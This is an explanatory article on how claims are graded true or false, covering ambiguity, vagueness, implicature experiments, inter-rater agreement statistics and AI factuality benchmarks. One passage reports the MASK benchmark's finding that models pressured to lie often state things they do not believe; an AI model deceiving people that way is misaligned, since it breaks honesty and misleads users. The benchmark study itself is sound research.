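# Scoring the truth of natural-language claims, and how courts handle ambiguity

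## What does it take to score a claim as true or false?

Scoring a claim's truth means giving it a verdict, which can be "true", "false", a label in between, or a number. A claim is a statement that someone puts forward as fact, together with the context in which they made it. Courts have scored claims for centuries and newspapers for decades. Automated graders, which are programs that usually combine a language model with web search, now do much of this work.

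Any grader, human or machine, has to decide what the claim means, what the evidence shows, and how strictly to judge the match between them. Most people make these three decisions at once without noticing. The decisions are easier to see if we work slowly through a familiar claim, such as "half of all marriages end in divorce."

### One claim, three decisions

The claim has several readings, meaning things it could reasonably mean. One reading compares the divorces in a year with the weddings in the same year. Zahler's *What Percentage of Marriages End in Divorce?* (2023) traces the popular figure to that comparison, following an old New York Times article. In 2003 the United States had 7.5 marriages and 3.8 divorces per 1,000 people, and 3.8 divided by 7.5 is 0.51. But most people who divorced in 2003 had married years earlier, so the ratio can rise just because fewer couples are marrying.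 That makes it a poor guide to the chance that a marriage will last, which is what a bride or groom wants to know. A claim about that chance also has more than one reading. It could concern couples who married in the 1970s, whose record is nearly complete, or couples marrying now, whose divorces nobody can count yet, and it could cover first marriages only or all marriages.

Suppose the grader picks today's couples. No record holds the answer, so demographers estimate it. They take the current risk of divorce among newlyweds, among couples married one year, two years and so on, and combine those risks as if a single group of couples had lived through them all. Yifeng Wan did this with 2023 survey data in the Institute for Family Studies' *No Longer a Coin Toss* and projected that 16% of first marriages would end in divorce within 10 years, 36% within 30 and 42% within 60. The institute promotes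 marriage, so a careful grader would want the figure confirmed elsewhere. The sociologist Philip Cohen had earlier estimated 52.7%, as Fortune (2016) reported. Some of the gap may come from different readings of the claim, since Cohen's figure covers all marriages and Wan's only first ones, and remarriages have historically been more likely to fail. Some of it may reflect real change between the two dates.

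Finally, the grader needs a threshold for how close to the facts, or how well proved, a claim must be to count as true. For example, "half" has no sharp cutoff, so the grader has to decide whether 42% qualifies.

| Reading | Figure | Verdict if "half" allows 5 points either way | Verdict if it allows 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorces against weddings in the same year (2003) | 51% | True | True |
| First marriages, at 2023 divorce risks | 42% | False | True |
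| All marriages, Philip Cohen's estimate | 52.7% | True | True |

The grader has to decide how much doubt to tolerate, as well as how close a claim must be to the truth. Wan's 42%, for example, holds only if today's divorce risks persist for sixty years. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue in *Truthful AI* that the acceptable likelihood of error should vary with the context. On their account, a statement that is more likely true than false can still fail if the speaker sounded far more certain than the evidence allowed.

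Two graders can agree on every fact and still give opposite verdicts. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems answer questions about the news, recorded its fact-checkers' reasons as well as their verdicts. It found that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim said that "most states" openly criticise the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure. To grade it, a fact-checker has to decide how many states count as "most" and how openly they must criticise it.

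### True, honest and supported

In conversation "that's not true" can be a correction or an accusation of lying. Grading has to keep the two apart. Evans and colleagues do it with three definitions, in which S stands for any statement and the arrow means "only if":

- Truthful: the speaker states S → S is true.
- Honest: the speaker states S → the speaker believes S.
- Undeluded: the speaker believes S → S is true.

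A speaker who is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because they say only what they believe and what they believe is true. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. A wedding guest who repeats the divorce figure in good faith is honest even if the figure is wrong, while a guest who repeats it believing it to be wrong is dishonest even if it turns out to be right. A speaker who never says anything meets all three definitions, so a good test also counts refusals.

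Support is another relation, this one between a claim and a particular document. A magazine article that gives the divorce rate as half supports that claim even if the article is wrong. A true claim can also lack support because the document doesn't address it.

Published tests of AI systems measure different members of this family, often under similar names. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty. It puts a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, then asks about the same fact neutrally, several times, to establish what the model "believes", meaning what it consistently answers when nothing pushes it to lie. The benchmark counts a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie and a belief that contradicts the facts as an inaccuracy, so its "accuracy" is the same thing as being undeluded. Ren and colleagues criticize developers for presenting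 truthfulness tests as evidence of honesty. They argue that such tests, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, mostly measure what a model knows.

Their results support the complaint. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Newer models have since replaced all of these, but one such case is enough to show that the two scores can move in opposite directions.

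Whether a source supports a claim is also a separate question from whether the claim is true. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of Google tests, all labelled "factuality". The Grounding test measures support. A model writes a long answer from a document, and the answer passes only if the document or the request backs every claim that needs backing. The Parametric test measures truth. The model answers short factual questions from memory, and a grader compares each answer with a reference answer. A companion test, Search, does much the same with web access. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on Grounding (74.2% to 69.0%) but lower on Parametric (63.2% to 76.4%). The comparison is rough, because the tests differ in more than what they measure. Still, the headline score, which averages these results with those of a test on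 images, would mislead anyone choosing a model to summarise contracts.

### What each scale of verdicts loses

The simplest scale has two labels, true and false. When there isn't enough evidence to settle a claim, the grader must still pick one, so the label depends on a default rule. Wilde and colleagues had their raters mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted it and "true" otherwise, even if the claim was ambiguous or a matter of legitimate disagreement. Cheng and colleagues gave the people who checked their Parametric questions nearly the opposite rule. An answer was inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if no support turned up online, or if sources conflicted. A disputed claim would therefore be labeled true in the first project and inaccurate in the second. Both rules are sensible for their purpose (Cheng and colleagues were removing doubtful questions from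 an exam), but readers can't tell from the label alone which rule was used.

A third label, "not enough evidence", spares the grader a forced guess but doesn't record the reason for the doubt. Perhaps nobody has studied the question, the studies conflict, or the wording is too unclear to check, and each of these calls for a different remedy. The label can also end up on a large share of the claims. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on fact-checkers' claims, and the most accurate, GPT-4o, declined to classify 43% of them. The grader for the Parametric test preserves some of the reason for the doubt by using two labels: "not attempted" when the model avoided the question, and "unknown" when the grader could not tell whether the answer matched the reference.

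Fact-checking organisations tend to prefer graded labels such as "mostly true" or "half true". These distinguish nearly true claims from false ones, but organisations may define them differently. Saju and colleagues had to reduce the labels of many organisations, in 30 languages, to five categories. "Half true" became "partly false/misleading", and "pants on fire", a label for the most ridiculous falsehoods, became "false". A middle label also doesn't show what is wrong with a claim. It can apply to a claim with one true half and one false half, or to a claim that is accurate in every word but still misleading.

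Scores from 0 to 1 look the most exact but may be the hardest to interpret. A score of 0.8 for the divorce claim could mean that the grader thinks it is 80% likely to be true, that the real share is fairly close to half, or that four out of five graders voted "true". A claim can be high on one of these measures and low on another. Someone deciding whether to publish a correction or withdraw a product must also still pick a cut-off.

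### Who needs the scores

Developers of AI systems are the heaviest users of claim scoring. They score claims to compare models, and they can also use the scores as a reward in training, in which case a model learns the grader's mistakes along with its good judgement. Wilde and colleagues put 3,135 prompts to each of four models, whose answers contained between 11 and 19 checkable claims on average, or roughly 190,000 claims in a single evaluation. The world's fact-checking organisations, of which there are more than 400, together publish about 110,000 checks a year, by an estimate that Saju and colleagues cite. No developer can hire enough people to check claims at that scale, so developers use automated graders.

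Fact-checkers need far fewer verdicts, but each has to hold up when the person who made the claim disputes it. Regulators want evidence that does not come from the company under scrutiny; Wilde and colleagues cite a US Senate bill of September 2025 on evaluating AI risks as a sign of that demand. Courts have the smallest caseload and the least freedom to abstain. Defamation, fraud and perjury cases can all depend on whether a statement was false, and a judge cannot leave a case undecided for lack of evidence. The burden of proof therefore determines which side loses if a fact stays unproved.

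### Agreement beyond chance

Anyone who relies on verdicts will want to know whether a second grader would have given the same ones. The obvious measure is the percentage of claims on which two raters agree, and it flatters them. As McHugh recounts in a 2012 article on the subject, the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out that raters will agree some of the time even when they are guessing. His statistic, Cohen's kappa, takes that part out:

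κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of claims on which the raters agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Take two raters who each mark 80 of 100 claims true, and who agree on 80 of them. Their verdicts must fall like this:

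| | Rater B: true | Rater B: false |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: true** | 70 | 10 |
| **Rater A: false** | 10 | 10 |

By chance alone, both raters would say "true" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the claims and both would say "false" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so Pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The table shows that when rater A marks a claim false, rater B agrees only half the time, which matters because people usually hire graders to find false claims.

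The same 80% agreement can be well above chance or slightly below it, depending on the mix of labels. If each rater marked half the claims true, kappa would be 0.60. If each marked 90% true, kappa would be −0.11, because the two would never agree that a claim was false. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) reports an extreme real case, a comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models across 7,763 failures in product recommendation. The two sides matched on 95.1% of failures, but one category made up about 96% of each side's total, so chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement, and kappa was only 0.29.

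This can change which grader a developer picks. Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges for the Grounding test on 320 answers that people had already rated. About 79% were rated as properly grounded, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right about 79% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the candidates, at 81%, but its published error rates imply that it caught only 10 of the 68 bad answers, for a kappa of 0.19. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the judges they chose instead, was right only 76% of the time but caught 33 of the 68, for a kappa of 0.31.

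When there are more than two raters, or some ratings are missing, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance (*RedactionBench*, 2026). For the two raters above, alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.32, or about 0.38. Krippendorff recommended at least 0.8, or at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions, according to *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026). A more lenient scale in common use labels values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair". The expert fact-checkers in NewsBench reached 0.39.

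Low kappa values also need careful interpretation. When one label dominates, chance agreement approaches actual agreement, and kappa can fall sharply even though the raters agree on the hard cases, as *AdversaBench* (2026) describes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside the corrected figures, which seems sensible. More fundamentally, statisticians can't observe chance agreement and have to estimate it, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* notes growing criticism of Cohen's method of estimating it. In the worked example, the statistician Kilem Gwet's alternative puts chance agreement at 0.32 instead of 0.68, which raises the score for the same hundred pairs of verdicts to 0.71.

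None of these statistics measures whether the raters are right. Two raters who both take the divorce claim to be about divorces and weddings in the same year will agree perfectly, but both will give the wrong answer to anyone who wants to know whether a marriage will last.

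## Why can one sentence be true on one reading and false on another?

Graders who share the same evidence can reach opposite verdicts if they take the claim to mean different things. A word may have two meanings, or the speaker may have left out a time or place, or may expect listeners to infer something unstated.

Statements with more than one reading appear even in tests that researchers built to have clear answers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) pooled items from 14 such tests, each a statement with a document that either supports it or doesn't. They first used a language model to remove statements that were too unclear to check, about 42% of the items. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which gives no clue to what "this" is. Of the 1,749 items in the final set, 159 (9.1%) were still ambiguous. The real share may well be higher, because people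 inspected only the 344 items where an AI grader had argued well for a verdict that contradicted the recorded answer.

The most common cause, at 38%, was a document that gave incomplete or indirect information. Vague or ambiguous wording accounted for 30%. Another 20% depended on knowledge that the document didn't supply (for example, that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United), and 10% on the precision of a number. Ambiguity also seems to be a leading reason why human raters disagree. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) draws that conclusion from Jiang and de Marneffe's study of a related task, in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another.

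### Words, grammar and missing context

*DIS2DIS* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025) studies claims that earlier raters had found hard to label, such as "the king of Cambodia does have power". The claim is false if "power" means legal authority, because the constitution gives the king no political power. If "power" means influence, the claim was arguably true of Norodom Sihanouk, whose word often carried great influence in the government when he held the throne.

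Grammar can have the same effect. When half the shops in a street are open, "all the shops are not open" is true if it means that not every shop is open, and false if it means that no shop is open.

Vagueness is a different problem, because a vague word can have a single meaning and still lack a sharp boundary. "The meeting started around 2pm" is true of a meeting that started at 2:03 and false of one that started at 4:00. For a meeting that started at 2:20, the verdict may depend on how much precision the grader is used to.

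Many claims are true on one reading and false on another because the speaker left out a time or a place. "Gold is the highest an album can go", another claim from Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, was true of American record awards in 1975 but false a year later, when the Platinum award was introduced. "You can get held back in 7th grade" is true in Germany and false in Norway. The speaker can also leave out the population, as in the divorce claim, where the figure for first marriages differs from the figure for all marriages. Listeners nearly always have to work out what a word like "all" covers. A host who says "all the beer is in the fridge" means the beer for the party, and a grader would be wrong to check the claim against all the beer in the world.

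Some claims take a further fact for granted, which linguists call a presupposition. The standard example is "the present king of France is bald". France has no king, so the claim can't be true, but it is less clear that it is false. Bertrand Russell thought it was, because he took the sentence to assert, among other things, that a king of France exists. P. F. Strawson replied that the sentence only presupposes a king, so without one the question of truth doesn't arise. Fact-checkers face the same problem. Suppose a factory that has never dumped waste in a river announces that it has "stopped dumping waste" there. One grader could mark the claim true because the factory isn't dumping waste now, and another could mark it false because it never did. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, found that annotators often disagreed about how to handle patients' claims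 that rested on a false premise.

Speakers also round off. Seo and colleagues describe a document that gives a figure as 1000.3 and a statement that rounds it to 1000, in a context where the exact number doesn't seem to matter. An engineer checking a tolerance might call the statement false, while almost anyone else would accept it. People use words that sound exact just as loosely. Wilde and colleagues report an AI-written claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Their automated judge failed the claim, although their experts had passed it. Whether failing it was pedantic depends on how much the remaining restrictions matter to the reader.

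The generic statement "birds fly" is false if it means that all birds fly, since penguins don't, but most people hear it as a claim about what birds typically do, and accept it. No fixed percentage explains which generics people accept. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "ducks are female" sounds false, although only female ducks lay eggs. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos cite research by Cimpian and colleagues showing that people accept generic statements on little evidence but draw strong conclusions from them. A reader might accept that "vaccines cause side effects" because of a few cases, then conclude that most vaccinated people have them.

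### How people judge "some"

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it. If a newspaper reports that a nursery "hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people", some readers will infer that it has a waiting list. Psychologists have studied the step from "some" to "not all" more closely than any other implicature. "Some" is strictly compatible with "all", but when a host says "some of the guests have arrived", listeners conclude that others are still on their way. The usual explanation, from the philosopher Paul Grice, is that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs, so a host who knew that all the guests had arrived would say "all".

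In *When children are more logical than adults* (2001), Ira Noveck tested which meaning of "some" people use when they judge whether a sentence is true. He asked people whether they agreed with sentences such as "Some giraffes have long necks". All giraffes have long necks, so the sentence is true if "some" means "some and possibly all" and false if it means "some but not all". To avoid steering the answers, Noveck used an experimenter who didn't know which sentences mattered and thought the study was about odd ones like "Some crows have radios". About 87% of the eight- and ten-year-old children accepted sentences like the giraffe one, but only 41% of the adults did.

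Only 15 adults took part, so the exact figure means little. But the split appeared again in a later study by Guasti and colleagues, in which 88% of seven-year-olds and 50% of adults accepted such sentences (described in Noveck and Sperber, 2007, *The why and how of experimental pragmatics*).

Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, measured how long adults took to judge sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals". They ran four experiments, and Noveck and Sperber summarise the results.

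| What participants had to do | Result for "Some elephants are mammals" |
|---|---|
| Read "some" as instructed, in two sessions | About 90% correct in 0.8 seconds for "possibly all"; about 60% correct in 1.4 seconds for "not all" |
| Agree or disagree that the sentence is false, again as instructed | About 90% correct in 4 seconds for "possibly all"; about 70% correct in nearly 6 seconds for "not all" |
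| Answer with no instruction about "some" | About 40% "true", 60% "false"; the "false" answers took longer (3.3 seconds against 2.7) |
| Answer within a time limit | 72% "true" with 0.9 seconds; 56% "true" with 3 seconds |

The second experiment tested whether people in the first were slower only because answering "false" takes longer than answering "true". It reversed the answers, so that people who read "some" as "some but not all" now had to agree, and they were still slower. Bott and Noveck were testing the theory that listeners infer "not all" automatically and cancel it only when the context demands. If that theory were right, the literal reading would take at least as long as the "not all" reading, but it was faster in every experiment.

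The less time people had, the more often they took the sentence literally (last row of the table), so hurried raters may give different verdicts from careful ones on the same claim. Practice can also change people's verdicts. In another of Noveck's experiments, a puppet told participants that there "might" be a parrot in a covered box, when the clues showed that there had to be one. 35% of adults agreed with the puppet. In a follow-up that gave people more practice at working out what the box could contain, 75% did.

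Even the answer options people are given can affect whether they judge a sentence wrong. In *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate*, Jasbi, Waldon and Degen (2019) showed people a card with a cat and a dog on it and a blindfolded character's guess: "There is a cat or a dog on the card." When the only options were "right" and "wrong", participants chose "wrong" 38% of the time. A second group, who could also answer "neither", chose "wrong" 23% of the time and "neither" 11%. Some people who call such a sentence false may therefore mean only that it describes the card poorly.

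These experiments probably don't show how often people draw the inference in conversation. *Complex Inferential Processes Are Needed for Implicature Comprehension* argues that judging general statements in isolation pushes even adults towards the literal reading. *Context-Sensitivity and Individual Differences in the Derivation of Scalar Implicature* adds that participants have to search their memories for exceptions. Someone who answers "true" to "some dogs have paws" may have drawn the inference and be thinking of a dog that lost its paws. But many graders also see claims in isolation, so the experiments may be more like grading than conversation.

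### What score should a borderline claim get?

Suppose Tom is 180 cm tall, and that this makes him a borderline case of "tall". Subtracting one millimetre from a tall man's height never seems to stop him being tall, yet subtracting enough millimetres must. Philosophers have drawn very different conclusions from this puzzle, and each would lead a grader to score "Tom is tall" differently.

Epistemicists believe that "tall" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover, perhaps at 181.3 cm. "Tom is tall" is then either true or false, and a grader who scores it 0.5 is reporting ignorance, as they would for a coin that has landed out of sight. It is hard to explain how speakers who have never agreed on a cutoff could have fixed one to the millimetre.

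Degree theorists think that truth comes in degrees, so "Tom is tall" might be 0.5 true even if we knew everything about Tom and English. This suits a numerical score, but it gives odd results when claims are combined. Under the usual rules, the negation of a claim scores 1 minus the claim's score, and two claims joined by "and" get the lower of their two scores. "Tom is tall and Tom is not tall" therefore scores 0.5, though it looks like a contradiction.

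Supervaluationists consider every reasonable way of making the word precise, such as "at least 178 cm" or "at least 183 cm". A claim is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. The contradiction about Tom is then false, as it should be. But "Tom is tall or Tom is not tall" is true even though neither half is true, which many people find hard to accept.

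| Account | "Tom is tall" | "Tom is tall and Tom is not tall" |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sharp boundary (epistemicism) | 1 or 0, but nobody can know which | 0 |
| Degrees of truth | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| True on every way of sharpening (supervaluationism) | No score | 0 |

The choice of theory can change the reported accuracy. Imagine an AI system that makes 100 claims, of which 80 are clearly true, 10 clearly false and 10 borderline. A degree theorist who gives each borderline claim 0.5 gets an accuracy of 85%. An epistemicist with no idea where the boundaries lie would also expect 85%, but would regard the real figure as unknown. A supervaluationist could drop the borderline claims and report 80 out of 90, or 89%, or could count them as not true and report 80%.

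Evans and colleagues don't take a side in this debate. They suggest scoring a clear claim by the probability that it is true, and giving a vague one like "it will happen around 2pm" a number between 0 and 1 for a "fuzzier notion of accuracy". This is workable and in practice similar to using degrees of truth, but it puts two different quantities, probability and closeness, on one scale.

### Averaging over the readings

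For a claim with several distinct readings, Evans and colleagues propose a weighted average. The evaluator lists the readings, gives each an accuracy score (a) and a weight (w), and adds up the products:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ, where the weights sum to 1

The weight of a reading is how likely listeners are to take the claim that way. The speaker's intended meaning doesn't count, because the aim is to protect listeners from deception.

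Their example is "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world". Everest is the tallest mountain but doesn't have the largest volume. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of listeners take "biggest" to mean tallest and 10% take it to mean largest by volume, and that the evaluator gives these readings accuracies of 0.99 and 0.01. The score is then

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.891 + 0.001 = 0.892

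The method improves on a snap verdict by making the grader write down the readings and by separating what a claim means from whether it is true. Evans and colleagues point out that several evaluators can then work from the same list of readings, that outsiders can see where a verdict came from, and that developers could automate one step before the other.

However, the result depends heavily on the weights. If a claim needs a score of 0.8 to count as true, the Everest claim passes only when at least 81% of listeners take "biggest" to mean tallest. An audience of geologists might not reach that figure. The result also depends on which readings are included. Mauna Kea in Hawaii is taller than Everest when measured from its base on the sea floor. If 20% of listeners had that measure in mind and only 70% meant height above sea level, the score would fall to about 0.70 with no change in the facts.

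An evaluator could set the weights by asking a sample of listeners, but the experiments on "some" show that their answers might depend on how long they have to respond. Taken at face value, Bott and Noveck's results would give "Some elephants are mammals" a score of about 0.72 if listeners had 0.9 seconds to respond and 0.56 if they had three seconds.

Evans and colleagues tentatively suggest a more specific question, which is how likely listeners think the speaker would be to claim a given reading if asked to clarify. Awkwardly, distrust of a salesman would then raise his score. People who distrust him expect him, when challenged, to claim he meant whichever reading is true, and that expectation would put more weight on the true reading.

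A speaker can also exploit the average directly. Suppose a company sells a supplement as "clinically tested". If 85% of readers take this to mean only that someone ran a trial, which is true, and 15% take it to mean that the trial showed a benefit, which is false, the claim scores 0.843 and passes a threshold of 0.8. That score is an average and doesn't describe any single reader's belief. Out of a million readers, 150,000 would believe something false, and they may be the ones who buy the product. A company with enough data on its customers could search for the wording that misleads as many of them as the threshold allows.

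Giving severe falsehoods more weight can make this worse. Evans and colleagues worry that when an evaluator averages over claims, a clear lie will count for too little beside many half-truths. One remedy they mention is to score each claim's falsity as (1 − accuracy) raised to some power. If the evaluator squares the supplement claim's overall shortfall, the penalty is (1 − 0.843)², or about 0.025, against 0.98 for an outright lie. The company would receive 2.5% of the penalty for a lie while deceiving 15% of its readers. Squaring each reading's shortfall before averaging gives 0.147, which is much closer to the harm done.

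A stricter rule would fail any claim that is false on a reading held by at least a tenth of the audience. It would fail the supplement company's claim, but also the Everest claim, and people would have to hedge many harmless remarks. At the other extreme, English libel courts settle on a single meaning. It is probably safest to publish each reading and its score along with any average, so that readers can see who would be misled and how badly.

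### Rewriting the claim

Another option is to rewrite the claim so that only one reading is left. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos call this claim disambiguation. Given a claim and a piece of evidence, a human or machine editor rewrites the claim so that the evidence clearly supports it. The Cambodian claim becomes "The king of Cambodia has no political power, but has had influence". Unlike a label such as "half true", the edit also shows the reader what was unclear about the original.

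One training set started with claims from common search queries, each paired with evidence from Wikipedia. Earlier raters had disagreed about most of these claims. Paid annotators rewrote each claim, and a second annotator then judged the new version as if it were an original. If it still wasn't clearly supported, the second annotator revised it again. After three failed revisions, the claim became "It is not clear from the evidence whether…". This process produced 1,501 items, and one edit was enough for only about half of the claims.

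Careless reading explains some of the difficulty. All the annotators took a qualifying test on the claim that Gold is the highest award an album can get. The evidence lists Platinum, Multi-Platinum and finally Diamond as higher awards, but 15% of the revisions named Platinum as the highest and 6% named Multi-Platinum. These annotators seem to have stopped reading once they found enough to reject the claim.

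Staliūnaitė and Vlachos then trained a small language model on the revisions and asked crowdworkers to judge its output on 50 claims. The crowdworkers accepted 72% of the model's rewrites, compared with 82% of the human ones and 27% of the claims left unchanged. An untrained general-purpose model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, reached 67%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both models are tiny by current standards, so 72% is better read as evidence that the task is feasible than as a limit on what AI can do. The human figure may matter more, since crowdworkers rejected nearly a fifth of the revisions people wrote.

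An editor who disambiguates a claim looks for a version that the evidence supports, whatever the speaker meant, and a grader needs to correct for this charity. Given "You can name your kid anything in America", a human editor wrote that this is true in Kentucky, while other states restrict length or obscenity. That is accurate and useful, but the original speaker made a much broader claim. A grader who scored only the rewritten versions would find almost everyone truthful. It would be fairer to write out the main readings, including the false ones, and give a verdict on each.

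Sometimes only the speaker knows what the readings are. One patient quoted in *Decide less, communicate more* wrote that there was proof that herbs help with "regulating the cycle". Some annotators took "regulating" to mean easing menstrual symptoms, and others took it to mean skipping periods. They struggled to agree even though the researchers had given them notes on the patient, the treatment and the outcome in question.

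## How often do careful people disagree about whether a claim is true?

The experts who rated claims for NewsBench disagreed about roughly one claim in five, even though conditions favored agreement. Wilde and colleagues interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders about how they judge political information. They used the interviews to write guidelines, which they revised with a second group of experts until agreement stopped improving. Specialists with fact-checking experience then rated about 300 claims from AI systems' answers. They could see the original question, the full answer and its date, so that nobody would fault an answer for missing later news. At least two specialists rated each claim, and a senior expert settled any dispute.

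Before the senior experts stepped in, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39. The same method produced much better agreement on other questions.

| What the experts judged | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Type of source (scholarly, journalistic, commercial and so on) | 0.83 |
| Whether an answer is politically neutral | 0.72 |
| Whether a cited outlet is under state control | 0.69 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 |
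| Whether a claim is true | 0.39 |

These experts agreed far more about neutrality than about truth, even though most people would consider neutrality more a matter of opinion. One likely reason is that the neutrality raters followed a flowchart with separate rules for each kind of question, while the fact-checkers had to judge for themselves how much evidence was enough.

By design, about a fifth of the test claims were false. If each specialist marked a fifth of the claims false, an alpha of 0.39 means that two specialists disagreed on about 20% of them, much like the two raters in the worked example for kappa.

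Most of these disputes were about how strictly to judge a claim rather than about the facts. For the claim about "most states" and the Security Council, a strict rater might require 97 of the UN's 193 members to be on the record, while a lenient one might accept joint statements by regional blocs. Because unclear claims count as true under the rules, all raters should have chosen the same label, but they still had to decide what counts as a clear contradiction.

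### A stricter AI judge

Wilde and colleagues also built an AI judge that runs on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and can search the web. They adjusted its instructions to bring its verdicts closer to the experts'. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "true" and "false", was 0.69. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a grader finds most of the claims that should get a label and rarely gives that label to others.

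The judge labeled too many claims false. Its published scores imply that it rejected about three quarters of the false claims but also about a quarter of the true ones. Since true claims were much more common, about half of its "false" verdicts contradicted the experts.

Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of cases, they found that the judge was correct or that the claim was ambiguous, as with the one about "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme. Including the "false" verdicts that the experts had agreed with, Wilde and colleagues estimated that roughly 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. This is encouraging, but the 60% includes both the experts' mistakes and cases where either verdict was reasonable. The review also covered only disputes in which the judge was stricter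 than the experts, so it could only improve the judge's record.

The judge then graded four models as they stood in May 2026. Newer models have since replaced them.

| Model | Answers with at least one false claim | Claims per answer | Claims marked false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

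The judge marked fewer than 5% of these claims false, although it had rejected about a quarter of the true claims in the test. The test claims must therefore have been much harder than typical ones, and the judge's error rate in the model comparison is unknown. The judge also runs partly on GPT-5.5, the model that ranked first, so it may miss the errors that model makes.

### Does it help to fix the evidence?

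Agreement is often higher when every rater works from the same document than when raters can look anywhere for evidence, as the NewsBench specialists could. In *ClimateCheck 2026*, Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues (2026) had five annotators decide whether the abstracts of scientific papers supported climate claims from social media, refuted them or gave too little information. The annotators' kappa was 0.73.

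Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, report even higher agreement. They collected 800 claims that reviewers had made about machine-learning papers, such as that a paper lacks a certain experiment. Two people sorted 300 of these claims into four categories, from "supported" to "not determined", with a kappa of about 0.96. The project's partly automated labels matched the pair's consensus on 90.3% of claims (kappa 0.87). Two language models did the initial labelling, but they disagreed on at least 40% of the 800 claims, and a person then chose between their labels.

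These figures hold only when labelers work from the same document. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues had the same two models label all 800 claims twice, once from the discussion between reviewers and authors and once from the paper, with a person settling disagreements both times. The two sets of labels matched on 175 claims. Kappa, calculated from the published totals, is about 0.02, which is about what chance would produce. The paper often didn't settle whether a claim was true, so "not determined" labels rose from 84 using the discussion to 359 using the paper.

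A shared document also helps less when raters have to infer something it doesn't state. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) studied AI-written claims about customer service calls, such as "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage." Without guidance, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.28. With the paper's step-by-step guide, kappa rose to 0.58. Annotators split each claim into parts, then checked the concrete words, the descriptive words, any feelings or attitudes, and the relations between the parts, in that order.

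Most of the remaining disputes were about feelings and causes. One customer was "concerned" that an insurance card hadn't arrived, and annotators disagreed about whether that made the customer frustrated. Another customer had switched plans and was happy with the new coverage but was also moving house, and either could have been the reason for the switch. After Shin and colleagues removed 31 claims about feelings and 53 about causes or other relations, 410 claims were left and kappa reached 0.82. That figure applies only to the claims people can agree on, which are part of what the software produces.

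### What kinds of wording divide people?

*AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these studies, turned yes-or-no questions from real web searches into 10,722 claims and paired them with Wikipedia passages, making 51,369 pairs. At least two people judged whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral. If either of the first two chose "supports" or "refutes", three more people judged the pair. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.49.

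Raters often knew when a claim was likely to divide them. They could mark a verdict as uncertain, or a neutral passage as relevant. Agreement (alpha) was 0.82 for claim-passage pairs that nobody had marked in either way, and 0.21 for pairs with at least five ratings that at least one rater had marked. Still, 11% of the unmarked pairs with at least five ratings received both "supports" and "refutes" ratings.

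To find out why, Glockner and colleagues examined the wording of 384 pairs. The last column of the table shows how much lower alpha tended to be when a feature was present.

| Feature | Example | Ratings | Change in alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK" | 1 supports, 4 neutral, 2 refutes | −0.65 |
| Missing time, place or condition | "You cannot have a skunk as a pet" | 1 supports, 1 neutral, 5 refutes | −0.61 |
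| Inference about what is likely | "It is rare to have 6 wisdom teeth" | 3 supports, 2 neutral | −0.56 |
| Presupposition | "The Queen Anne's Revenge was a real ship" | 4 supports, 1 neutral | −0.38 |
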